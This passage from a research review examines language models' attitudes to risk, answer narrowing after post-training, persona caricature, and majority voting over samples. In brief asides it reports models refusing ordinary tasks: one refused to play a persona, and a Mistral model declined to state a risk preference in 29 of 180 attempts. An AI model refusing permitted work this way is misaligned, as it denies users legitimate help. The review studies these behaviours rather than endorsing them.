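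u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Here γ = 0 means risk neutrality and a larger γ means more aversion. When γ = 1, u(x) is the logarithm of x.

The researchers tried about ten kinds of function and checked how often the best one predicted choices left out of the fitting. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 70% for the base model and 94% for the instruct version, where guessing would give 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 75% and 83%. The Qwen comparison is less reliable because the published accuracies for the two Qwen models are identical to two decimal places for six of the seven functions in the same table, which looks like a copying error.

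Epstein-Zin utility, which economists designed for choices over time, fit Llama's choices best. In a single lottery, the paper's version ranks options the same way as constant relative risk aversion, apart from a small constant added for numerical stability. Yet constant relative risk aversion predicted only 56% of the instruct model's choices. The difference in fit therefore probably comes from the fitting procedure and is weak evidence of how the model decides.

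The fitted aversion was 0.91 for the base version of Llama, with wide uncertainty, and 3.53 for the instruct version. Taken at face value, the base estimate makes option A equivalent to a sure $142 and B to about $128, so the base model would choose A. The instruct estimate makes A equivalent to only $123 and B to $127, so the instruct model would choose B. Post-training thus seems to have made this model's default both more cautious and more consistent, although the change on the questionnaire was only two points.

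The reasoning variant was the hardest to fit, with an accuracy of 60%, but not all reasoning models are this hard to fit. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a related model of choice to the full DeepSeek-R1 and found a correlation of 0.98 with its choices. However, a function can predict choices well even when its parameters are meaningless. The same fits put the loss-aversion parameter at 1,000 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.01 for GPT-4.1, and neither value represents a believable attitude to losses.

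### Setting a precise attitude

Prompts gave only coarse control over the models' attitudes to risk. A word such as "cautious" indicates which way the attitude should shift but not how far, and the same set of cautious prompts produced a score of 15.9 in one Qwen model and 25.0 in another.

Instructions about risk can also change decisions they shouldn't affect. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to be risk-seeking made it bid far too much, while other models reacted less. This is a form of caricature, because a risk-seeking person would have no reason to bid differently.

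To specify an exact attitude to risk, Wang and colleagues chose a target utility function, used it to generate up to 40 sample choices and put them in the prompt. Adding more examples did not make the models better at predicting the target's next choice. This is another failure of few-shot steerability, but the researchers report it in all their models, including the base ones, so post-training can't be the only cause.

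Further training worked much better. After DPO on choices from a function with γ = 1, the instruct version of Llama matched 92% of new choices. Even that function could predict only 94%, because the generated choices included some randomness.

The trained attitude carried over only partly to other tests. On the 13-item questionnaire, that version scored 24.9, and a version trained on a strongly risk-seeking function scored 28.9. This four-point difference is small compared with the 27.5-point difference between the bold and cautious prompts. On a broader survey given to versions of the base Qwen model, the differences were largest for financial risks and smaller for health, social and ethical risks.

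The most risk-seeking version also rated the activities as less dangerous, so training had changed its perception of risk as well as its willingness to take risks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) proposes measuring the two separately, by examining what a model decides given how risky it believes a situation to be. The distinction matters for a medic's assistant, which should be able to act boldly without underestimating the danger.

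### Why the two studies seem to conflict

One explanation is that ordinary instruction tuning gives a model practice in doing what the prompt asks, whereas the Mistral versions learned only from examples of good assistant behaviour, with no practice in taking on different attitudes. This could explain why the combined version became so unresponsive, but not why the single-value versions became more responsive than the model they started from. One untested possibility is that even a few dozen conversations taught the model to follow its instructions more closely, before further training made its answers rigid.

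The starting models also differed. The Mistral model barely reacted to being told to be bold or cautious, so fine-tuning could not reduce its response to those instructions by much. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the base version of Llama, whose gap grew by 17.7 points after post-training, compared with 8.4 for Qwen. The Mistral model also wasn't strictly a base model. The company OpenPipe had already optimised it, and it declined to state a risk preference in 29 of 180 attempts. Ouyang and colleagues therefore measured the effect of a little more fine-tuning, not of post-training as a whole.

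A third possibility is that questionnaires and money bets measure different things. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested this on 54 models in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* and included the 29 that answered coherently enough. Models that scored as more risk-tolerant on questionnaires also gave riskier advice about real people's dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. The models' lottery choices did not predict that advice. In the earlier survey of 30 models by Ouyang and colleagues, models that mostly described themselves as risk-loving staked $1.55 more of their $10 on average, but self-description explained less than 3% of the variation in stakes.

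The questionnaire results may therefore be a better guide to how a model would advise someone, although Fish and colleagues studied default attitudes, not instructed ones. A difference between tests cannot explain the whole conflict, because on the same $10 bet, three of the Mistral versions showed a wide range of risk attitudes when instructed and the fourth showed almost none. The content and amount of training, together with the weak starting model, fit the figures better.

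### Attitudes to risk in current models

The 2026 measurements cover much stronger models, but they compare finished models and mostly test defaults. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, where a token is an abstract unit of payment. They measured the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the safe option. A risk-neutral model's certainty equivalent is about 9.5 on their scale, because it gambles when the sure amount is 9 and has no reason to at 10.

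Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49. The newer models also gave nearly the same answer however the researchers worded or arranged the question. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models increasingly calculate the gamble's average payoff, compare it with the sure amount and choose the larger. In support, they found that earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

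Fish and colleagues saw the same behaviour in lotteries with $10 prizes, which many models treated as mathematics problems. Differences between models appeared only when the prizes were at least $1,000. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems with one correct answer might indirectly encourage models to treat lotteries as mathematics problems. But the models also differ in size and in many other ways, and Mikaelson and colleagues could not separate the effects of scale from those of post-training.

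A model that is risk neutral on small bets can be risk averse on large ones. When the average payoff of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk neutral to accepting a sure payment about 8% below the average. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from accepting about 5% below the average to 15% below.

Some models were also more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a human. Claude Opus 5's was 9.10 and 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in both cases. A test in which a model gambles with its own tokens could therefore poorly predict how it would treat a patient.

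Claude Opus 5 was the clearest exception to the trend toward risk neutrality. It was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, a manager of teachers' pensions had to choose between a fund with a steady return and one with a higher average return but an even chance of doing badly. Opus 5 acknowledged the higher average but chose the steady fund, because a shortfall would harm people who could not easily recover from it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in this scenario, but they chose the higher average in most of the others. Making models more capable therefore does not always make them risk-neutral.

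Models from different developers differ enough in their attitudes to risk to affect their advice. In the study by Fish and colleagues, Grok 4.20 gave much riskier answers to people's dilemmas than GPT-5.6 Terra did. But the 29 models varied less in their attitudes than the 547 human participants did, and were slightly more risk-averse. The researchers also found no clear sign that models gave riskier advice to more risk-tolerant users. That estimate was imprecise, and the users had not described their attitudes directly, so it is better evidence about the models' defaults than about what they could do on request.

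Models' choices also change more abruptly than people's. As the sure amount rises, people usually shift gradually from gambling to playing safe, sometimes choosing each in the middle range. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most leading models switch almost completely between one amount and the next, although Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes shifted gradually. Repeatedly sampling a model that switches sharply would reproduce one attitude to risk rather than the mixture found in a population.

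Language models also differ from people in how they weigh losses. *Loss aversion* is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and economists call the ratio of the two weights λ. With λ = 2, a person needs a possible gain of $20 to accept an even chance of losing $10. Estimates for people are close to 2, but *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found values between 0.88 and 1.59 in nine models, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports values of about 1 for Qwen3 models that reason before answering. A model with λ near 1 would by default accept many bets that most people refuse, so it is a poor stand-in for a typical human decision-maker unless instructions or further training can make it more loss-averse.

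## Minority, extreme and unexpected preferences

The loss of unusual preferences covers four cases that researchers often treat as one problem. The lost view may be rare, at the end of a scale, unexpected given a person's other views, or one that the developer has decided the model should not adopt. The table gives an invented triage example of each.

| Case | Example | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
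| Minority view | One medic in ten would treat the defender before a more badly injured thief | The model makes that choice far less than 10% of the time, or never |
| Extreme view | A medic rates the importance of moral desert 5 out of 5 | The model drifts to the middle of the scale, or exaggerates the view when told to adopt it |
| Unexpected combination | A medic follows protocol strictly but takes large risks where protocol is silent | The model drops one trait because it rarely accompanies the other |
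| Excluded view | A medic wants to rank patients by religion | The model adopts the view, or it also rejects legitimate styles that resemble it |

An extreme view can be popular, and unexpected combinations of views are common. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calculates from a Pew Research Center survey that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. A model could therefore match the popularity of each view and still be wrong about which views many individuals hold together.

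### Averages that hide missing answers

Suppose people rate a statement from 1 to 5, and 10% choose 1, 20% choose 2, 40% choose 3, 20% choose 4 and 10% choose 5. A model's percentages for the same ratings are 0, 5, 90, 5 and 0. Both averages are 3, so comparing them shows no error. But the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 1.2 for the people and 0.1 for the model.

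Half of the model's probability would also have to move to different answers to match the human percentages, a measure called the total variation distance. One person in five chose 1 or 5, answers the model never gave. A model that ignored the question and gave each answer 20% of the time would do better, because only 20% of its probability would have to move.

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, found a similar problem in real data. They used an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in South Korea, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The models followed the differences between experimental conditions reasonably well, but none came closer to the human distribution of quantities bought than a baseline that used the pooled human distribution for every condition. Even models that matched the human averages well could do worse than this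 baseline.

### Base and post-trained models on surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how well models match a population, compared nine models with US survey respondents. Four were base models, and the other five had further training on human demonstrations or feedback. Researchers still cite the study as evidence that simulated respondents do not match the human distribution of opinions.

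Sorensen and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in the Spectrum Tuning paper, using the same three pairs of models as in their few-shot tests. They gave each model a description of a setting and a question, measured the probability it assigned to each valid answer, and compared the result with a target distribution. The seven datasets covered opinions, personality, books, films and random draws. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance quoted earlier, so zero still means a perfect match but the numbers are smaller.

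| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.083 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.075 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.090 | 0.150 |

The post-trained version matched the target less well in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception in the paper's results was Llama's predictions of draws from an urn, although the paper's text states that the post-trained version did worse on every task.

The base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers. This measure does not show that weakness, because the researchers rescaled the valid part before comparing it with the target. Anyone who sampled such a model directly would have to throw away about half of its answers.

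The measure may also be unfair to post-trained models, because the probabilities they give to the first token of an answer often don't match the answer they go on to write (*Probable but Not Valid*, 2026). *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked post-trained models to state a percentage for each option, which worked much better than reading their token probabilities, but still read base models' probabilities directly.

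SimBench combines 20 datasets of human answers. On its scale, 100 is a perfect match and zero is no better than giving every option equal probability. By the basic formula, the model in the five-point example would score −150. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

In 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered it on the most divisive ones. The effect changed from positive to negative at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (people choose every option equally often). On a question with two options, that is a split of about 76/24. The 60/40 disagreement over the thief has an entropy of 0.97 and the five-point example has 0.91, so both fall in the range where post-training lowered the score.

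The researchers estimated that the models' narrower answers subtracted 1.74 points on average, while everything else about post-training added 6.46, probably because the models followed the task better. Some of that gain may come from questioning the base and post-trained models differently. Also, a model that can state a population's percentages accurately might not reproduce them when someone samples its answers one at a time.

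The leading models did best on stated opinions and worse on choices, including risky gambles and moral dilemmas, which are closer to decision styles than opinions are. They also did worse when answering for a specific group than for the whole population, by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. These figures probably overstate the usual difficulty, because the researchers picked questions on which the groups differed most.

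Surveys from 2026 mostly agree that post-trained models vary too little. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), researchers collected 200 answers from each model to each short scenario. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied less than people's. The base models' answers varied more, but many more of them were invalid, and the paper warns against reading much into the base models' results.

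However, a 2024 comparison of 43 models on the American Community Survey, summarised in *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), found that the models' answers had consistently higher entropy than people's and were biased by the order in which the material appeared. A model that picks options by their position can produce a wide spread of answers without representing anyone's views.

### From the middle of the scale to caricature

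By default, models tend to avoid the ends of a scale. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o and a Gemini model descriptions of consumers and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 of how likely each consumer was to buy a product. Most real consumers had answered 4 or 5. The models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, so they failed to reproduce an extreme view that many consumers held.

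The models still ranked the products fairly well, because they tended to give their occasional 2s to products that people rated lower and their 4s to products that people rated higher. When the researchers changed the prompt to encourage higher ratings, the spread of answers became slightly more realistic but the ranking got worse. Making a model's answers more varied can therefore remove information that its narrow answers contained.

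Describing a personality in the prompt can instead make a model exaggerate the differences between groups. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight post-trained models 1,144 invented personas built from 26 kinds of attribute and had them complete a 44-item personality questionnaire. They measured exaggeration with Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Differences between human groups usually have a d of 0.1 to 0.5.

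In every model that ranked the personas' traits nearly correctly, the difference between personas assigned high and low levels of a trait had a d above 6, and in Qwen3-32B it reached 13.7. On a five-point scale, a d of 13.7 could mean that high personas average 4.5 and low ones 1.5, with almost all personas within half a point of their group's average. A user who asked for an outgoing person would nearly always get an extremely outgoing one.

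The human figures describe ordinary groups, not people selected for high or low scores, so they are an imperfect comparison. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of a population differ by a d of about 4.1. The models' gaps are still larger than that, but by much less than the comparison with ordinary groups suggests.

On moral judgements, some of the same models erased differences between personas instead of exaggerating them. Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas in 17 of 131 ethical scenarios. In every model, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral ratings. The study has no human ratings of these scenarios, so we can't tell how much ideology should have mattered. Still, the results show that a model's performance on a personality test is a poor guide to whether it can represent different ways of deciding.

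The models also described people mainly by their most visible attributes. Of the self-introductions they wrote for the personas, 89% mentioned gender and 86% mentioned country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. In extreme cases, a model refused to play a persona.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of real respondents who had at least one simulated persona close to them. It fell from 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 in a version further trained to role-play literary characters. They tested no base models, so their results can't show how much of the caricature comes from ordinary post-training. Models can also have more trouble reaching the low end of an attribute than the high end (see the section on recovering range without retraining).

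### People whose views don't fit together

Liu and colleagues gave models personas that combined a demographic group with a stance, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. A persona was unexpected, or *incongruous*, if members of the group were less likely than others to take that stance. They used 60 stances related to politics, race and gender, and collected 50 statements from each model for every persona. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested stance, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators. The table gives the share of statements that supported the requested stance, averaged over seven models.

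| Topic | No group named | Expected combination | Unexpected combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, steerability was 9.7 percentage points lower for unexpected personas than for expected ones. The first column shows that models could usually argue for the same stances, such as higher military spending, when the prompt named no group. Describing the speaker as liberal made a model more likely to argue against higher spending. A short instruction that names a medic's profession or background along with a decision style could have the same effect.

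Preference training improved steerability but made the statements written for each persona less varied. The next table compares versions of Llama 2. Semantic diversity measures how much statements for the same persona differ, counting only those that took the requested stance.

| Training | Average steerability | Semantic diversity, 7B | Semantic diversity, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.1% | 0.522 | 0.535 |
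| DPO | 87.8% | 0.431 | 0.478 |
| RLHF | 90.3% | 0.353 | 0.415 |

The RLHF models' narrower range is not just a result of making fewer mistakes, because the diversity measure leaves out statements that took the wrong side. But the RLHF versions' training data differed from that of the SFT and DPO versions, so the method may not be the only cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most steerable model in the study, had the narrowest range, with a semantic diversity of 0.186.

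A model's survey answers barely predicted which stances it could take. Models were more steerable toward the side they chose by default only 51.5% of the time, close to chance.

The models exaggerated a group's typical features less when the persona's stance was unusual for the group, with an average exaggeration score of 0.114 compared with 0.146. A more specific description can therefore reduce caricature, although the model is also more likely to ignore the unusual part.

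*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) introduces QuirkyMind, a training method for this problem. It represents a person's backstory and the current question both as ordinary tokens, which preserve the exact wording, and as a single embedding, which summarises the meaning and changes little when the wording changes. A small network turns the embedding into extra inputs that the language model receives along with the tokens.

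The method then simulates a conversation and alternates between two kinds of training. One pulls the model's internal state toward the answer the person actually gave and away from the other options, which is meant to stop the persona from drifting toward a stereotype. The other trains the model to express that answer in words. Finally, the method adapts the model to a particular task by adding small sets of weights and leaving the original ones fixed.

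With Llama 3.1 8B, QuirkyMind correctly predicted 40.7% of answers from Pew survey respondents who were not in the training data. A prompt alone reached 28.8%, and the added weights without the rest of the method reached 28.4%. With Qwen and Mistral models, accuracy improved by about 10 percentage points.

These gains are weaker evidence about unexpected views than they seem, because the accuracy figures combine expected and unexpected answers. In addition, about two-fifths of Llama's improvement came from politics, where its accuracy rose from 13.8% to 48.4%. All three models scored exactly 13.8% on politics without the method, which suggests they were all giving the same default answer. Llama's accuracy on religion fell slightly.

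QuirkyMind may have made the personas more distinctive partly by exaggerating them, although the paper says it avoids stereotypes. On a separate set of conversations, its exaggeration score was 0.862, compared with 0.725 for standard fine-tuning. Its answers were also more varied and easier to tell apart from generic ones.

### Whose feedback trains the model

Annotators' backgrounds can affect which views a model loses. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases.

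Men found the answers an estimated 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than differences in average scores.

They then used DPO to train seven small models on feedback from one group at a time, with equal amounts of data from each. Answers were 3.4 percentage points less toxic after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional awareness was 5.0 points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.7 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

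Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores may reflect some groups' idea of emotional awareness more closely than others'. A higher score therefore does not mean that a group's feedback was better. Agreement within each group was also low, so a model trained on one group's pooled ratings still does not reflect the views of many of that group's members.

How the researchers handled disagreement affected toxicity more than the annotators' gender did. The table shows how much each approach reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

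| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that discarding it suppresses minority perspectives. The amount of data offers an alternative explanation, because keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings as there were answers, while requiring unanimity removed most of the answers. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked nearly as well as keeping them all, which suggests that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. Unlike a majority vote, an average changes when a dissenter feels strongly.

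However, the outcome was lower toxicity, not a closer match to anyone's views. A model could become less toxic by learning from dissenters yet give every user the same kind of answer. Preference training on pooled ratings would still tend to amplify the majority, as an earlier section explains.

Reward models can also favour some users without any developer choosing this. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six reward models and language models acting as judges, and found that they leaned toward secular values and wordy, confident answers. The researchers then gave the models a user's full profile, with about 200 value statements and four style preferences, and asked which of two answers the user would prefer. The best models were right less than 75% of the time.

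With only the relevant parts of the profile, accuracy was above 99%. That figure is high partly because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. The gap still suggests that the judges had trouble finding the preference that mattered among many that didn't. When values and style pointed to different answers, the judges tended to follow style.

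### Which styles a developer should exclude

Some tendencies, such as a medic ranking patients by religion, do not count as decision styles because the options they favour are not defensible. Patients have not agreed to the system's values, and they are the ones harmed if a user makes the system cruel or prejudiced. Faithful steering can also help people do harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that steering models toward political stances could help someone produce misinformation or manipulate users.

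In practice, excluding one style tends to exclude similar styles too. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had language models play 800 fictional characters at four moral levels, then had another model penalise anything out of character. Average scores were 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish characters and 2.62 for villains.

The largest drop came when the characters became selfish, before they became malicious. Selfishness is an ordinary part of human behaviour, and a simulated market or negotiation without it would give misleading results. The models were especially poor at playing deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. A user could mistake the aggression for a faithful portrayal, whereas a refusal would at least make the limit clear.

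Yi and colleagues attribute the problem to safety training, but they could not test this directly because they compared finished models. *SimBench* contains similar evidence with the same weakness. Even the best models often predicted people's answers to questions about manipulativeness and conspiracy theories less accurately than if they had assigned every answer the same probability. They also did very badly at predicting how funny people would find jokes, though safety training would probably not suppress judgments about humor.

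Moving a model away from its usual persona does not reliably widen the range of people it can represent. When *The Assistant Axis* (2026) altered Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity to push it away from its assistant persona, the model took on the human roles in its prompts less often and tended toward a mystical character instead.

The right limit also depends on how the model is used. Predicting how many people would push ahead of others in an evacuation requires a model to represent selfish choices, and the prediction could save lives. Letting the same tendency decide which patients get treated first would be much harder to defend. A developer could permit the first use and block the second, but a request that only tells the model to answer as a selfish person may not indicate which use it is for.

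## What narrowing does to voting over repeated samples

*Self-consistency* means sampling a model several times on one question and returning the most frequent answer. It can raise accuracy considerably, but only if the model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Post-trained models do this less often than base models. On questions with no single right answer, voting can remove a minority decision style.

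### What a vote converges on

Developers mostly use self-consistency on problems where the model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning may differ from sample to sample, but the vote counts only the final answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result for PaLM-540B, a Google model. Voting over 40 samples raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

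Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 68% of the time with five samples, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 32%, 15% and 2% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. A right answer with a probability of 30% will win a large vote if the model's mistakes scatter over many different answers, but will lose if a single wrong answer has a probability of 35%.

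*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that as the number of samples grows, voting accuracy on a question approaches 100% only if the right answer is the model's most likely one. *Best-of-N* sampling, which keeps the best of N samples, needs only one good sample. For example, a right answer with a probability of 10% appears at least once in 16 samples 81% of the time, but it would almost never win a vote against a wrong answer with a probability of 90%.

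Variety therefore helps best-of-N more dependably than it helps voting. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o-mini's answers more varied by adding ideas from four models to its prompts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 100 samples rose from 73% to 79%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions, it rose from 78.5% to 87%. The varied prompts did not consistently improve voting results on MATH.

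The difficulty with best-of-N is picking the good sample. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) drew eight samples per problem from Qwen3-1.7B on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. A single sample was right 35.7% of the time, and a vote among the eight was right 45.9% of the time. At least one of the eight was right 61.4% of the time, but the one a reward model picked was right only 40.3% of the time.

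The reward model did beat voting, 18.4% to 15.4%, when Qwen answered without reasoning first. A third method trained a model to read all eight solutions and write a final one. On the samples with reasoning, this method scored 50.0%, and its advantage over voting was largest when few of the samples agreed.

### Voting with a narrowed model

If training only sharpens a model's distribution, the most likely answer stays the same and becomes more likely. A single sample from the sharpened model gives much the same result as a vote over many samples from the original, and voting over more samples from the sharpened model adds little.

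Average accuracy can hide how narrowing affects voting. A model that is right 60% of the time on every two-answer question has the same average accuracy as one that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. A majority vote over many samples would bring the first model close to 100% but leave the second at 60%, because its samples never disagree.

In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues took votes over 16 samples. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24.4 points, from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised the final Think model's by only 0.4 points, from 93.0% to 93.4%. The RL-Zero models, which had kept most of the base model's variety, gained 22 to 26 points. The researchers say Think gained little because 16 nearly identical correct answers carry no more information than one.

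One objection is that Think had little room to improve. On GSM8K, every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. Choosing perfectly among Think's samples would have added only about 1 to 4 points, compared with 39 for the base model.

Comparing models that start from similar accuracy avoids this problem.

| Task | Model | One answer | Vote of 16 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
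| MATH-Algebra | RL-Zero-Math | about 49% | about 64% | 15 |
| MATH-Algebra | Think, reasoning suppressed | 48.6% | about 56% | 7 |
| MATH-Algebra | Base | 50.0% | 59.4% | 9.4 |
| MATH-Geometry | Base | 20.5% | 24.6% | 4.1 |
| MATH-Geometry | Think after DPO, reasoning suppressed | 19.6% | 23.2% | 3.6 |
| CRUXEval | Base | 16.4% | 36.0% | 19.6 |
| CRUXEval | Think | 15.8% | 29.4% | 13.6 |
| CRUXEval | Instruct | 18.0% | 21.0% | 3.0 |

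Karouzos and colleagues highlight the top two rows. RL-Zero-Math's correct solutions varied about twice as much in meaning as those of Think without its reasoning, and RL-Zero-Math gained about twice as much from voting. They conclude that, at equal accuracy, models with more varied correct solutions consistently gain more from voting.

The base model's results don't fit that conclusion well. Its correct algebra solutions were exactly as varied as RL-Zero-Math's, yet it gained 9.4 points, closer to Think's 7 than to RL-Zero-Math's 15. In geometry, its correct solutions were more than twice as varied as Think's, but their gains differed by only half a point.

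The fit is poor partly because a vote ignores differences between solutions that end in the same answer. The vote's outcome depends on whether the right answer is more common than any wrong one, and the variety of correct solutions doesn't measure that. The Think models in these pairs were also at a disadvantage because they had to work with their reasoning suppressed, which their training had not prepared them for.

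CRUXEval, which asks a model to predict what a short program will output, gives a cleaner comparison because all three models worked in their normal way. The base model gained the most from voting and Instruct the least. But Instruct gave the right answer at least once in 16 tries on 76.2% of the problems, compared with 61.0% for the base model. Instruct could still produce right answers, but they rarely won the vote. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that narrowed models often gain less from voting, by an amount that varies greatly between tasks.

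### Votes that make answers worse

Voting lowers accuracy wherever a wrong answer is the most likely one. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and voting made every Olmo 3 model slightly worse on it. The base model fell from 10.0% to 8.6% and Think from 8.6% to 6.9%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop to narrowing, because a model that is confident in a misconception repeats it in every sample. But the base model's loss suggests that a common misconception is enough to cause the drop, with or without narrowing.

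*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. With 64 samples per question, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

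Both results can be true because voting removes lucky answers. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost never be right. Many questions lose a little in this way, while a smaller number gain as much as 70 points, so voting still slightly increases the total number of right answers. The Llama model was barely better than guessing to begin with, which makes its result less surprising.

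Agreement among the samples was a poor sign that the vote was right. On questions where at least three-quarters of a model's samples agreed, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% of the time for Llama. Bahuguna cites a similar result from Zhang and colleagues' 2026 test of two stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions. About 60% of those models' errors stayed largely the same when the researchers reworded the question. When all of a triage system's samples agree, that may likewise reflect only a strong default.

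It is not yet known whether voting hurts performance on as many questions for models that reason at length. Bahuguna tried to test three such models but could not get comparable results on a small budget, mainly because the models reached the length limit before answering.

A wider spread of answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined votes of five samples from small Qwen and Gemma models. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Storing the models' weights at lower precision spread the answers more widely and made such narrow wins more common, raising them from 72% to 84% of questions for Qwen. A vote can therefore fail because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, or because its answers are so scattered that chance decides the winner.

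*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted questions by how often a single sample answered them correctly, and found that voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones.

Replacing the vote's answer with one from a checking method can turn a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls the first change a rescue and the second a regression. When programs checked answers to competition problems, similar overall gains came with different numbers of regressions, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would not know how many right answers had been lost.

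### Whether base models win with enough samples

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks removes solutions that the base model could find. They usually measure *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better with one attempt, but that base models overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that the base models could already reason in all the ways the trained models did, and in some ways that training had removed.

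A model that leads on one attempt can fall behind over many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while a trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. The trained model leads 60% to 5% on the first attempt, but its score stays at 60% with more attempts. The base model's expected share of problems solved at least once passes 60% at the 18th attempt and reaches 99% by the 100th.

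Some studies found no such reversal. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B trained with reinforcement learning stayed well ahead of the models they started from. But the comparison stopped at 16 attempts, which may be too few for a reversal to appear.

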